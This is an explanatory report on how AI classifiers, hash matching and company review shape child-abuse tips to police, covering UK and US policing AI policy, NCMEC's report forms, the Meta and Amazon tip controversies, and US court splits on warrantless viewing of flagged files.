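In 2023, Britain's chief constables endorsed a covenant on AI that commits forces to lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust use. Their national AI strategy builds on it. Neither is a statute, and a suspect can't sue a force merely for departing from them. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, publishes more detailed guidance on data-driven technology. Officers should normally follow such guidance but may depart from it for a clear reason, so a force that ignored it would at least have to explain why.

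The government launched a national centre, PoliceAI, on 10 June 2026, with £75 million over three years. According to the announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the College hosts the centre, which will identify and test AI tools and spread them across all forces in England and Wales. It will also supply forces with deepfake detectors and arrange independent tests of AI models for accuracy and bias. The announcement gives the centre no legal power to stop a force from using a tool, although the centre has reportedly asked forces to pause some uses.

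The work closest to child-abuse investigations is a set of pilots in up to ten forces, where AI will help officers triage, summarise and disclose digital evidence. Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) dates the trials to 2026–27 and the expansion to all forces to 2027. The government announced this national rollout before it had any results from the trials. It justifies the rollout partly by speed, citing a kidnapping investigation in which AI processed 800 hours of footage in three hours and the suspect pleaded guilty early. It doesn't mention how much of the footage an officer then watched or what the software missed.

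PoliceAI will also publish a register of the AI tools that police use, which it is developing with CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University. The government promised a first version by the autumn of 2026. A defence lawyer could learn from the register that a force uses a certain classifier, which the lawyer must know before asking about its error rate. The register won't show whether anyone opened the file in a particular case, so the lawyer will need the force's own records to find that out.

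### The American federal memorandum

In the United States, the main policy on government use of AI is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office known as M-25-21. It binds federal agencies such as the FBI, but not states, cities or counties, whose officers make up most ICAC task forces. Federal grants to the task forces don't by themselves change that, because the memorandum covers only AI developed, used or acquired by or on behalf of federal agencies. It is less clear whether the memorandum applies when federal agents and local officers share a tool in a joint investigation.

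The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on interests such as someone's civil liberties or privacy. Vought lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI plays that role, though an agency can rebut the presumption in writing. The listed uses relevant to child-abuse cases include identifying suspects, matching faces, monitoring social media and applying digital forensic techniques. Translation is also listed if it directly informs an agency's decision, whereas the EU's draft guidelines don't treat translation as evaluating evidence.

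The memorandum doesn't cover plain hash matching, because it excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Its requirements therefore don't apply when a federal agent relies on a wrong entry in a hash list.

An agency must test high-impact AI before using it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the AI must review that assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". Where appropriate, people affected by an AI-assisted decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, until April 2026, and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet these requirements.

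The memorandum has much less detail than the EU's Article 14 on what the person overseeing the system must be able to do. It also exempts small pilots if an agency's chief AI officer approves them, and that officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would raise overall risks or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to the budget office and, where the law allows, publish a summary.

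An AI tool can fall outside these rules if a person carefully reviews its output. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, the federal personnel office (OPM) takes the view that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the reasoning before adopting the result. The guidance is about hiring, but the same reasoning would apply to an agent who opens an image and reaches an independent conclusion about it.

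This makes some sense, since a decision that a person has properly justified depends less on the software. But an agency may overestimate how independent its reviewers are, and so also avoid the duties to test and monitor the software. The EU's approach is safer in this respect, because a high-risk system must meet the technical requirements whether or not someone checks its output.

Vought also states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. A defendant therefore can't ask a court to dismiss a case merely because an agency failed to train the person who used its classifier. The usual consequences are administrative, such as the agency having to switch the tool off.

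### Guidance for police in other countries

Police in Australia and New Zealand have shared a set of AI principles since 2023, including human oversight, accountability, fairness and reliability. The principles guide the forces' policies but don't create a legal right to have a person check a match or a flag.

INTERPOL, which helps police forces cooperate across borders, and UNICRI, a United Nations research institute on crime, publish a toolkit for police who want to adopt AI responsibly. It contains principles and questionnaires for assessing a force's readiness and a system's risks. *Assessing technology in law enforcement* (2025) sets out a similar exercise, in which police describe the moral problem and the people it affects, weigh transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability, then justify a choice. One of its worked examples is a chatbot meant to prevent child sexual abuse online.

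Such exercises are most useful before a force buys a tool, when it can still require features such as a record of who opened each file. They are less useful to a detective reviewing a flag. Ben Green, in a survey of oversight policies, also questions whether people can do the checking that such documents assign to them.

### Which duties are binding

| Text | Whom it binds | What it requires of human review | What may follow a breach |
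|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | | | |
| AI Act, Article 14 and Article 26 | Providers and users of high-risk AI in the EU, from 2 December 2027 | Trained people able to override the system; two people to confirm a biometric match, unless the law exempts police | Fines, though each state decides how far they apply to public bodies |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Police in EU states, through national law | No seriously adverse decision by machine alone, unless a law with safeguards allows it | Action by data protection authorities or national courts |
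| *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended | UK police and other law-enforcement bodies | Human intervention on request, or later reconsideration if an exemption applies; stricter rule for sensitive data | Regulatory orders, fines or compensation |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies only | "Suitable" oversight and trained operators for high-impact AI | The agency must stop using the AI; no new rights for defendants |
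| **Guidance** | | | |
| Draft EU guidelines on high-risk AI | Nobody | None of their own; they interpret which tools the Act covers | None directly |
| UK chiefs' covenant and strategy; College of Policing guidance | UK forces, as policy | Responsible and accountable use; reasons for departing from College guidance | Internal or professional criticism |
| Australia and New Zealand police principles | Police in both countries, as policy | Human oversight | Depends on each force |
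| INTERPOL and UNICRI toolkit | Forces that choose to use it | Assessment of risks and safeguards | None |

### A classifier flag that leads to a home search

Suppose a platform's classifier flags a picture in a private account as new CSAM and nobody at the company opens it. The tip reaches a detective, who learns the subscriber's name from the internet provider. The detective doesn't open the picture either before obtaining a warrant and searching the subscriber's home. About nine in ten such flags would be wrong at the illustrative error rates used earlier for a company scanning uploads.

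In an EU country, the AI Act's oversight rules probably wouldn't apply even after December 2027, because the company ran the classifier for itself and the Commission's draft excludes CSAM detection from the evidence category. Article 11 of the older directive is more relevant, since a search has a serious effect on a household. The police would argue that the decision wasn't solely automated because a detective requested the warrant and a judge approved it. That defence is plausible even though neither had seen the picture, but its success would depend on how the national courts treat a person who relies entirely on the classifier's label.

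British police could make the same argument but would have to show that the human involvement was meaningful. If they failed, the family's lawyer might argue that a suspicion of possessing CSAM is information about the subscriber's sex life, and so sensitive. If that argument succeeded, the search would be unlawful under the data protection rules unless another law authorised such a decision. If the data weren't sensitive, the force could rely on the exemption for investigations and have an officer reconsider the decision afterwards. That officer might open the picture, see an ordinary holiday photograph and return the family's phones, but it would be too late to prevent the search.

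The British force would be in a much stronger position if the detective opened the picture before applying for the warrant, but that wouldn't show whether the subscriber had uploaded it. To be meaningfully involved in a decision to search a particular home, the detective should also have checked the date and time of the upload, the internet provider's answer and any sign that someone else controlled the account.

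If the detective worked for a state or local task force in the United States, M-25-21 wouldn't apply. It probably wouldn't apply to an FBI agent either, because the AI belonged to the company, but it could if the agent ran the picture through the FBI's own classifier and relied mainly on the score. The main protection for an American household is therefore ordinary search-warrant law, which requires a judge to find probable cause. The most obvious way to check the flag is to open the picture, but in some American courts that may require a warrant because nobody at the company has viewed it.

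## Review by technology companies before a tip reaches police

A moderator at the company that flagged a picture can open it without a warrant. If nobody at the company does, checking the picture becomes harder for everyone who handles the tip afterwards. US law requires companies to report apparent CSAM but doesn't require a person to look at it first. Each company decides whether to have someone look, and may decide differently for different products.

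### What the company enters on the form

When a company's software flags an upload, the company can have a moderator confirm or reject the flag, or let the software file the tip automatically. Amazon Photos has human reviewers verify its hash matches. In 2025 it reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts, according to Amazon's transparency report. Meta sends many of its tips without human review.

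NCMEC receives a form with fields for the account, the time and the IP address, and boxes to tick for each file. Stanford Internet Observatory reproduces part of the form from February 2024, with boxes labelled "File Viewed by Company", "Potential Meme" and "Generative AI". NCMEC then adds what it can about the user's location, labels the tip "referral" or "informational", and passes it to a police unit.

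The "File Viewed by Company" box has the greatest effect on what happens next. If the company ticks it, NCMEC's analysts can open the file and describe it for the police. Otherwise, the analysts must treat the file as unseen, even if a moderator viewed it. Companies often leave the box blank. In parts of the United States, police then need a warrant to open the file, which can take days or weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*, a summary of reporting by the Guardian. It could be worse if a company ticks the box by mistake, because an officer might open the file without a warrant and give the defence grounds to challenge the search.

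Some companies attach chat logs to tips without any of their staff having read them. Grossman and colleagues point out that police may then need a warrant to read the logs. Many customers can share one IP address, so police may also need the port number, which helps tell their devices apart. Meta began including port numbers only in January 2025.

| Entry | What can happen if it is missing or wrong |
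|---|---|
| "File Viewed by Company" | NCMEC leaves the file closed and police may need a warrant |
| "Potential Meme" | A detective receives a well-known joke as a normal referral |
| Upload IP address | NCMEC can't work out which force should investigate |
| Port number | Police can't tell which device behind a shared address made the upload |
| Surrounding chat | Police can't judge what an excerpt means |
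| Warning that someone may have hacked the account | Police investigate the account's owner |
| "Generative AI" | Nobody can tell what part AI played |

### Why similar tips hide different risks

Many people interviewed for the Stanford study valued the tip line highly. The study's main criticism is that officers can't tell which tips to investigate first, a more basic problem than the number of tips. A moderator couldn't have helped the study's imaginary detective choose between the two tips about decades-old images, because the moderator would correctly confirm that both images are illegal.

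More information about the uploader might help. Grossman and colleagues suggest that NCMEC could check whether the IP address is already known for sharing CSAM on peer-to-peer networks, where users exchange files directly. It could also link tips that contain the same wording, because blackmail gangs discard email addresses and phone numbers after one use but reuse their sentences. The form has no structured field for chat, which makes such comparisons and automatic translation harder. Even when NCMEC links two tips, a police force's software may not show the link.

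Companies leave fields on the form empty because executives don't want to spend engineers' time on it, they lose experienced staff, or, at small companies, they may not know what police need. NCMEC is reluctant to put detailed advice in writing because of a 2016 ruling in which a federal appeals court treated it as part of the government. If NCMEC told a company what to look for or report, a court might treat the company's voluntary scan as a government search. New moderators therefore learn from larger platforms or industry groups.

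Moderators skip pictures they already recognise because there is little point in looking at abuse again. This is sensible, but it can create work for police when the picture is a meme. If the company ticks "Potential Meme", NCMEC labels the tip informational and American police can easily set it aside. However, small alterations to a picture can prevent automatic recognition, and some companies haven't built a reliable way to tick the box. The imaginary detective needs 15 minutes to close three such tips. At that pace, 300 tips about one meme would take about three working days.

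The study recommends that companies hire investigators and give engineers time to complete the form properly, and that an organisation other than NCMEC publish a guide to the most useful fields, which would avoid the legal problem. It calls for Congress to fund more engineers at NCMEC without taking the money from the task forces, and for the Supreme Court to settle when police need a warrant. The researchers also want NCMEC and the task forces to let outsiders study how tips relate to arrests and identified victims. Without that research, any ranking of tips, by a person or a model, would rely largely on guesswork.

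### Meta's tips in the New Mexico trial

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on its platforms, and the 2026 trial produced unusually detailed evidence about tips. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tip line, testified that she warned Meta in writing in 2023 that its tips lacked credibility with police. Meta kept reporting the same memes, and its tips about hacked accounts named only the original owners. About two-thirds of the task forces were declining Meta's tips at the time, according to *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026). McNulty also testified that Meta had improved over about the previous two years, and that the law lets companies choose what details to provide.

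Jonathan Talley, who commands New Mexico's task force, testified that about 75% of Meta's tips for the state required a warrant because nobody at Meta had reviewed them. No other platform had such a high rate. He called most of Meta's tips "junk tips". In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge relied on this testimony to find that Meta's practice placed a unique burden on the state's police.

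"Junk" here means a tip that police can't act on, not a tip about an innocent picture. A tip about a genuine CSAM video is junk if nothing in it identifies the uploader, and an unreviewed tip can still lead police to a child. If Meta's moderators opened every file, police would need far fewer warrants, but they would still receive many tips with no usable information. Some of Meta's tips were useful. Another investigator testified that the task force receives dozens of tips a month about the sexual blackmail of New Mexico victims on Instagram.

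Meta gave its account in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, during the second phase of the trial. Meta (2026) attributes the surge in its enticement tips since 2024 partly to the REPORT Act, which added child sex trafficking and online enticement to what companies must report. Federal law does encourage over-reporting, because companies face large fines for knowingly failing to report but not for reporting too much.

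In the letter, Meta also blames NCMEC for part of the load. In September 2025, Meta and NCMEC introduced a new category for tips about sexual messages to children without aggravating factors, which NCMEC was supposed to label informational. A coding error at NCMEC sent these tips straight to the task forces instead. Meta found the error in January 2026 and says tips without CSAM fell by about 45% as a result. If that figure is right, the error caused a large part of the task forces' burden that winter.

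Neither explanation accounts for the 2023 complaints, which came before both the Act and the coding error. They don't explain the warrants either, because a duty to report more kinds of behaviour doesn't prevent a moderator from opening a picture.

Meta's letter describes another problem that viewing the reported file would not have solved. Meta uses a classifier to predict whether someone who claims to be an adult is really a child, based on their profile, activity and contacts. It reported suspected exploitation of such users without adequately explaining why it thought they were minors. Police couldn't get court approval to request records on that basis, and they lacked the staff to visit every possible child. Since March 2025, Meta has explained the technology in its tips and included users' profile text, along with at least 30 messages of conversation in text-based tips. Detectives can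 now look for signs of the person's age rather than rely on the prediction.

In March 2026 the jury decided that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. That verdict concerned what Meta had told young people about risks on its platforms. In August the judge also found that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance, mainly through the sexual exploitation of children and harm to their mental health. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that he ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, restrictions on AI chatbots and warnings about risks. These changes concern how children use the platforms, not how Meta files tips. Meta has no deadline for making them and plans to appeal.

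### What Amazon's "Generative AI" tips were

In July 2025 the New York Times reported, under a headline about a flood of AI-generated images, that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related tips in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. In January 2026 Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that 380,000 of the 485,000 tips came from Amazon, and that none of Amazon's tips concerned an AI-generated image.

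Amazon collected pictures and videos from the public web to train its AI models. Before using them, it compared them with a database of known CSAM and reported the matches with the "Generative AI" box ticked. Under the form's technical instructions, the box means that the file itself is believed to be AI-generated. In practice, companies also tick it when someone asks a chatbot for CSAM or uploads a known CSAM image in a prompt, or when the file is found in training data, as in Amazon's case.

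Pfefferkorn at first understood all 380,000 tips to be matches to known CSAM. But The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) reports that Amazon had told Bloomberg it used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives. In April, Amazon (2026) gave Grassley the results of a human review of the whole year's tips. Reviewers confirmed 4,376 of 1,098,047 suspected items as CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 99.6% as false positives.

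A "hash match" can be wrong almost every time, as Amazon's were. Exact matches between unrelated files are extremely rare, which suggests that Amazon used a perceptual hash with a very loose setting. Its software wrongly flagged fewer than 6 in every 10,000 of the billions of items it scanned, but real CSAM was so rare in the material that these errors made up nearly all its flags.

Nobody at NCMEC or in a police force could have found the mistake by reviewing the tips. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the tips contained neither the file nor its hash, and it learned about the false positives only about a week before the Bloomberg article appeared. The only useful human review took place at Amazon, after it had filed more than a million tips. The missing details had one benefit, because police with no user or location to pursue had no reason to search anyone's home over a false match.

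Amazon initially said it lacked the data to make the tips usable. By April, however, it had reviewed them and sent NCMEC the web addresses it had for confirmed items. It could presumably have done at least some of this before filing the tips.

NCMEC later broke down the AI-related tips for the whole of 2025. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* gives these figures:

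| What the tip concerned | Tips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training-data matches | 1.1 million |
| Use of AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| An AI connection that NCMEC couldn't identify | over 133,000 |
| Attempts to create CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| CSAM that companies said they found in training data | over 12,000 |
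| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, including exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

A police chief who used the 2025 headline to plan staffing would have prepared for a very different problem from the one in this table. AI-generated CSAM exists, but a single tick box doesn't measure how much of it there is.

### The photograph a father took for a doctor

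Amazon's false matches were easy to reject once a person looked at them. Kashmir Hill described a harder case in the New York Times in 2022, in which Google's reviewers looked at the flagged material and still misjudged it.

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and the doctor used them to prescribe antibiotics. The father's phone automatically copied the pictures to his Google account. Google's software flagged them, a human reviewer confirmed the flag, and Google closed the account and filed a tip. The father lost years of emails and family photographs, as well as the phone number Google supplied.

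San Francisco police obtained warrants for the contents of the father's Google account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator, who had tried to contact the father but found that his phone number and email address no longer worked, concluded that no crime had occurred. The father sent the police report to Google and appealed again, but Google refused to restore the account.

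Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. It also cited another video in the account, which showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. The father thought the video probably showed an innocent family moment. Police had access to the account's contents and cleared him, which is strong evidence that Google's interpretation was wrong.

A reviewer who sees only the photograph may have no way to know that a doctor requested it. Asking the father before filing would sometimes be dangerous, because a real abuser could destroy evidence or threaten the child. But once police had closed the case, Google had the explanation and the police's conclusion, and could have corrected its decision without putting an investigation at risk. Hill found a similar case in Houston, where police also cleared a father and Google kept his account closed.

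### How many tips turn out not to be criminal

Foreign police figures give some idea of how often companies report material that isn't criminal, but they don't all measure the same thing. The clearest are from Germany, where the BKA reported that 48% of the tips it received in 2024 were not relevant under German criminal law.

Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020. According to figures that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, obtained and published in 2022, 852 of them (20%) contained CSAM and 471 (11%) did not. The other two-thirds fall into neither group, so the figures don't show that 80% of the referrals were false alarms.

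Opponents of scanning often quote a Swiss federal police estimate that about 80% of reports are not criminally relevant. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, used it in his campaign against EU scanning rules. The figure usually appears without a year or a definition, so it is much weaker evidence than the German count.

| Country | Year | Share not criminal | What the figure measures |
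|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2024 | 48% | Tips with no relevance under German criminal law |
| Ireland | 2020 | 11% | Referrals that police found did not contain CSAM |
| Switzerland | Usually not given | About 80% | Reports described as not criminally relevant |

These percentages combine hash matches with classifier flags, reviewed files with unreviewed ones, and software mistakes with differences between countries' laws, so none of them is a classifier's error rate.

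A wrong tip can also leave a record. The ICCL found that Irish police kept data about people even after establishing that the reported material wasn't CSAM, and argued that this was unlawful. Police have some reason to keep old tips, since a second tip may reveal a pattern, but that reason doesn't apply if the first was a picture of children on a beach. An officer who later sees two tips against the same name may take the second more seriously because of the first, even though both may come from the same kind of software error. If a force must keep such a record for audit, it could at least remove the person's name from searches and mark the tip as false. Amazon's retractions show that companies can correct tips in bulk, but a retraction at NCMEC doesn't by itself delete a copy that a foreign force has already saved.

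### Proposals for better tips

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* proposed that people review what AI systems flag before a company reports it. It also proposed that each tip identify the suspect and the victim where possible, include the file and its hash, and give the place and time. For suspected grooming, it said companies should include enough of the conversation to show what it means. It also said they should combine files from the same user or incident into one tip.

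OpenAI also wants companies to label material as confirmed or very likely AI-generated, suspected of being AI-generated, or of unknown origin. That would help police decide whether they may be looking for a real child. But the labels wouldn't have prevented the confusion over Amazon, because they don't show how a company found the material. The form would also need a separate entry for files found in training data.

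These proposals are voluntary, and human review would fix only some of the faults that NCMEC reported to Grassley in March. A moderator would probably catch the unrelated material that TikTok and Discord kept sending. But only 4% of Grindr's tips in 2025 included any location information, and more than 90% of X.AI's tips were at first unusable because they contained too little information about the user. Those companies had to change what their systems sent, and X.AI later resubmitted all its past tips with more information.

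Senator Grassley questioned eight companies that together sent 81% of the tips in 2025. By August, all eight had taken substantive steps, according to an NCMEC letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them. The announcement promotes Grassley's own inquiry and gives no new error rates, so it is too early to know how much the tips have improved.

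The labour cost of review looks manageable for a large company. Meta filed just over 2 million tips about CSAM images and videos in the last quarter of 2025. If each contained one file and a moderator checked 200 an hour, the rate the Home Office gave for manual grading, the work would take about 10,000 hours, or roughly 20 full-time staff for three months. Tips with several files would require more hours, and checking conversations would take longer. Small companies with few moderators could find it much harder to meet the same standard.

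The moderators would also have to look at the abuse. Companies could reduce this exposure by not showing them exact copies of files that a colleague has already confirmed as abuse. American courts disagree on whether that earlier review allows police to open the new copy without a warrant.

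## When US police need a warrant to open a file no person has viewed

The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before they search someone's private papers or belongings, and several appeals courts have applied it to email and files stored online. If police open a file unlawfully, a judge may exclude it from the trial along with whatever it led to, including CSAM from a later search of the suspect's home. The Amendment restrains only the government, so Google can scan its customers' accounts without a warrant. The law is much less clear about what a detective may do when Google's software has flagged a file that nobody at Google has opened.

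### The private search doctrine

The main ruling is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *United States v. Jacobsen*. FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel and found a tube made of duct tape, with four plastic bags of white powder inside. They put everything back and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent reopened the parcel without a warrant, took out the bags and tested some of the powder, which was cocaine.

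The Court held that the agent needed no warrant to reopen the parcel, because the employees had already seen the contents and there was a "virtual certainty" that the agent would find nothing else of significance. Under this private search doctrine, police may repeat a private party's search, but they need a warrant or some other legal justification to go beyond it. The chemical test went beyond the employees' search, because they hadn't tested the powder. The Court still allowed the test because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing cocaine.

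Four years earlier, in *Walter v. United States*, the Court had ruled against the police. A shipment of films went to the wrong company. Employees there read the explicit labels and held one film up to the light but could not see what was on it. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector without a warrant. The justices in the majority disagreed about why this was unlawful, but under the leading opinion, watching the films was a new search because the employees could only guess at the contents.

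A detective can therefore open a picture without a warrant if a moderator has already opened it, and appeals courts almost uniformly agree. But this applies only to the files the moderator viewed. The blog post *Defendant Had Reasonable Expectation of Privacy in Google Drive Files* (2026) describes *United States v. Lowers*, in which Google's software flagged 156 files in one account. A Google employee and someone at NCMEC both viewed the same 31 files. Police in Virginia then opened at least three of the other 125, and the appeals court held that they should have had a warrant.

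### Why NCMEC's analysts can't simply look

*United States v. Ackerman*, a 2016 ruling by the federal appeals court in Denver, made it risky for NCMEC's analysts to open every file they receive. AOL's software had found a match for one of the four attachments in an email, which AOL forwarded to NCMEC. An analyst there opened the email and all four attachments. Police can repeat an ordinary private organisation's search without a warrant, but Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote in the court's opinion that NCMEC was part of the government. He found that the analyst had exposed private material that AOL had never examined. He didn't decide whether the analyst could have opened only the matched attachment.

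NCMEC has a federal charter, receives public money and runs the national clearing house for tips, but not every court thinks this makes it governmental. Easterbrook (2026), in *United States v. Blocker*, notes that the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi disagreed with *Ackerman* in 2021, and that his own court in Chicago has only assumed that *Ackerman* is right. NCMEC handles tips for the whole country and can't easily know which court will hear a case, so it leaves a file closed unless the company has ticked the box showing that someone viewed it. As a result, the first person to see a file may be a detective who has had to apply for a warrant, even if the file is a meme that an analyst might have recognised in seconds.

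### Whether a hash match counts as a search

Federal appeals courts, called circuits, each cover a group of states, and their rulings bind the federal trial courts there. Six circuits have ruled on whether police may open a file without a warrant after a hash match alone, three on each side. Until the US Supreme Court settles the question, state courts can interpret the Fourth Amendment for themselves, and a Wisconsin court has done so.

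| Court | Case | States include | Warrant needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | California, Washington | Yes |
| Second Circuit | *Maher* (2024) | New York, Connecticut | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (March 2026) | Virginia, Maryland | Yes |
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | Texas, Louisiana | No |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | Ohio, Michigan | No |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* (July 2026) | Florida, Georgia | No |
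| Wisconsin Supreme Court | *Gasper* (January 2026) | Wisconsin | No |

*United States v. Maher* (Raggi, 2024) gives the fullest argument for requiring a warrant. Ryan Maher uploaded an image to his Gmail account in January 2020, and its hash matched one on Google's list. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the image. A New York State Police investigator opened it without a warrant, then used a description of it to get a warrant for Maher's email accounts. Police later searched his home and found about 4,000 images and five videos.

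In Raggi's view, the investigator learned more than Google had. The match showed that two hashes were equal, but not how old the child was or what was happening in the picture. Google couldn't have supplied those details, because it apparently keeps only the hash of a known image. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned the same way in *Wilson*, where Google's label gave only a broad category, a sex act involving a prepubescent child.

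Raggi also relied on the principle that Fourth Amendment rights are personal. A Google reviewer had once viewed the same image in a file that wasn't Maher's. Maher couldn't have challenged that search, so the government couldn't use it to deny his privacy in his own unopened file.

On this view, police need a warrant however accurate the match is, though an accurate match gives a judge reason to grant one. A footnote in *Jacobsen* states that police can't open a closed container merely because a private party has told them it holds something illegal. In an earlier Second Circuit case, police needed a warrant to open a parcel even though the person who had packed and mailed it told them it contained stolen property.

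Newsom (2026) gives the best answer to this question in *United States v. Brillhart*. Google had reported four files from Richard Brillhart's accounts, three after a person viewed them and one after a hash match. The officer who opened the fourth knew from the tip that a reviewer had previously viewed a file with the same hash and judged it to be CSAM. Newsom concluded that the software had merely saved a second person from having to confirm the first person's judgment. In his view, the limits of a private search depend on which files the company examined, not how closely it examined them. His court had long allowed agents to study a video more thoroughly than the private person who first watched it.

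Newsom also rejects the comparison that Raggi and others draw with the film labels in *Walter*, because a person writes a label to describe a film, whereas a program calculates a hash from the file's own data. He writes that the hash "is the content", which is an overstatement, since nobody can turn a 32-character hash back into a picture. But his argument requires only that two files with the same hash are the same file.

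The older rulings on Newsom's side give different reasons. In *Reddick*, the Fifth Circuit compared opening the file to the chemical test in *Jacobsen*. That comparison is weak, because the test could only give a yes or a no, while an officer who opens a picture sees everything in it. The Sixth Circuit rejected the comparison in *Miller* and relied instead on the accuracy of the matching. It cited odds of an accidental match from one in a billion to one in 9.2 quintillion, figures the defendant hadn't challenged. In *Maher* and *Lowers*, by contrast, the prosecution had offered no evidence that Google's matching was reliable.

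For an exact match, the courts mostly agree on the facts and disagree about whether near-certainty can replace a warrant. Raggi's position follows *Jacobsen* more closely, because the FedEx employees had opened the same parcel that the agent reopened. Newsom's position better reflects how little privacy is at stake, since an innocent customer is very unlikely to have a file whose hash equals that of known CSAM. The main danger for that customer is a wrong entry on the list, such as a lawful picture of a young-looking adult. Every exact copy of that picture would match, and the Sixth Circuit's reasoning would still let police open it, because a company's mistake about whether an item is legal doesn't stop police from re-examining that item.

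### Similar pictures and new pictures

"Virtual certainty" is much harder to claim when the match is inexact. Pan (2026) considered Google's tool for videos in *United States v. Johnson*, an appeal in Washington, DC. The tool flags a video if any part of it matches part of a known one, even if the video is a slightly modified copy or mixes the known clip with other footage. A correct flag could therefore lead a detective to open a long video when Google's reviewers had seen only a few seconds of it, in another file. The detective might then see more abuse, or innocent family footage, that the reviewers had not seen.

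Pan declined to decide whether police needed a warrant in those circumstances and wrote that she knew of no court that had approved an inexact match. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had arguably approved one six months earlier in *State v. Gasper*. In that case, Snapchat's PhotoDNA software flagged a 16-second video, and NCMEC's system matched it to visually similar files that NCMEC staff had already categorised. An analyst at the Wisconsin Department of Justice was the first person to open the video and did so without a warrant. A detective testified that PhotoDNA compares pieces of a file for similarity and that he had never known it to flag anything that wasn't pornographic.

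The majority applied the reasoning from the exact-match cases and described PhotoDNA as performing a "pixel-by-pixel analysis". That describes an exact hash better than a perceptual one, which is useful because it can still match an image after some pixels change. One detective's good experience also doesn't establish an error rate. Amazon's deliberately loose matching in 2025 was wrong 99.6% of the time. A judge therefore can't tell whether a perceptual match is virtually certain without knowing how much difference between images the company's setting allows.

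Some of the supposedly exact matches may have been perceptual too. A Google manager's statement in *Maher* referred to finding "exact or very similar images". According to the Wisconsin majority, the software in *Reddick* was PhotoDNA, although the Fifth Circuit had treated its hashes as unique to each image's data. The courts didn't always establish that a match was exact, even though their split is usually described as a disagreement about exact matches.

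The case for opening a file without a warrant is weakest when a classifier has flagged a new picture. No reviewer has seen the picture or anything close to it, so police would not be repeating an earlier viewing. The Wisconsin majority quotes another court's explanation of virtual certainty, which allows no more than a remote possibility that the officer will discover something significant that the private party hadn't. The chance that a flag is wrong is more than remote. Human reviewers at Yubo rejected 13% of the cases flagged as new CSAM or grooming, and about 91% of flags were wrong in the illustration of a company scanning uploads. When such a flag is wrong, the officer who opens the file sees an innocent person's private photograph, perhaps of their own child in the bath.

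None of these appeals decided whether police may open a file based on a classifier's flag. Newsom expressly left open whether a private search must involve a human, because a person had reviewed the image in *Brillhart* at some point. The Second Circuit's 2020 order in *United States v. Wilbert* comes closer to answering the question. The chat service's software relied on shapes, colours and other features of an image, and the court found that an officer had needed a warrant to view an image that no employee had reviewed. But the order isn't binding, and Raggi's short account of it doesn't establish whether the software was a classifier.

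*Gasper* partly supports the opposite result. The majority said it didn't matter whether anyone at Snapchat had viewed the video and saw no need to decide whether PhotoDNA was reliable. A prosecutor could cite both points to defend an officer who opened a picture because of a classifier score. But the majority also required virtual certainty, which an unreliable program can't provide.

| Type of flag | What a person has already seen | What an officer might newly discover | Rulings |
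|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash match | The same picture, in another file | Details of the abuse, or a lawful picture listed by mistake | Circuits split three to three |
| Perceptual match | A similar picture, or part of the video | A different picture, or unrelated footage | *Gasper* allowed it; *Johnson* left it open |
| Classifier flag | Nothing | A private and innocent picture | None of these appeals decided it |

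### Consent in the terms of service

Prosecutors can also argue that users may have consented to the search, or given up their privacy, by accepting terms of service that let a company inspect their files and report crimes. If courts accepted this argument, all these distinctions would be unnecessary.

In May 2026, Easterbrook accepted the consent argument in *Blocker*. Dropbox had found CSAM in files that Adam Blocker was sharing and sent it to NCMEC, and the FBI then got a warrant. Dropbox's terms allowed it to examine files for illegal use and to disclose information for five purposes, such as complying with the law or preventing abuse of its service. Easterbrook held that Blocker had agreed to this, even if he never read the terms.

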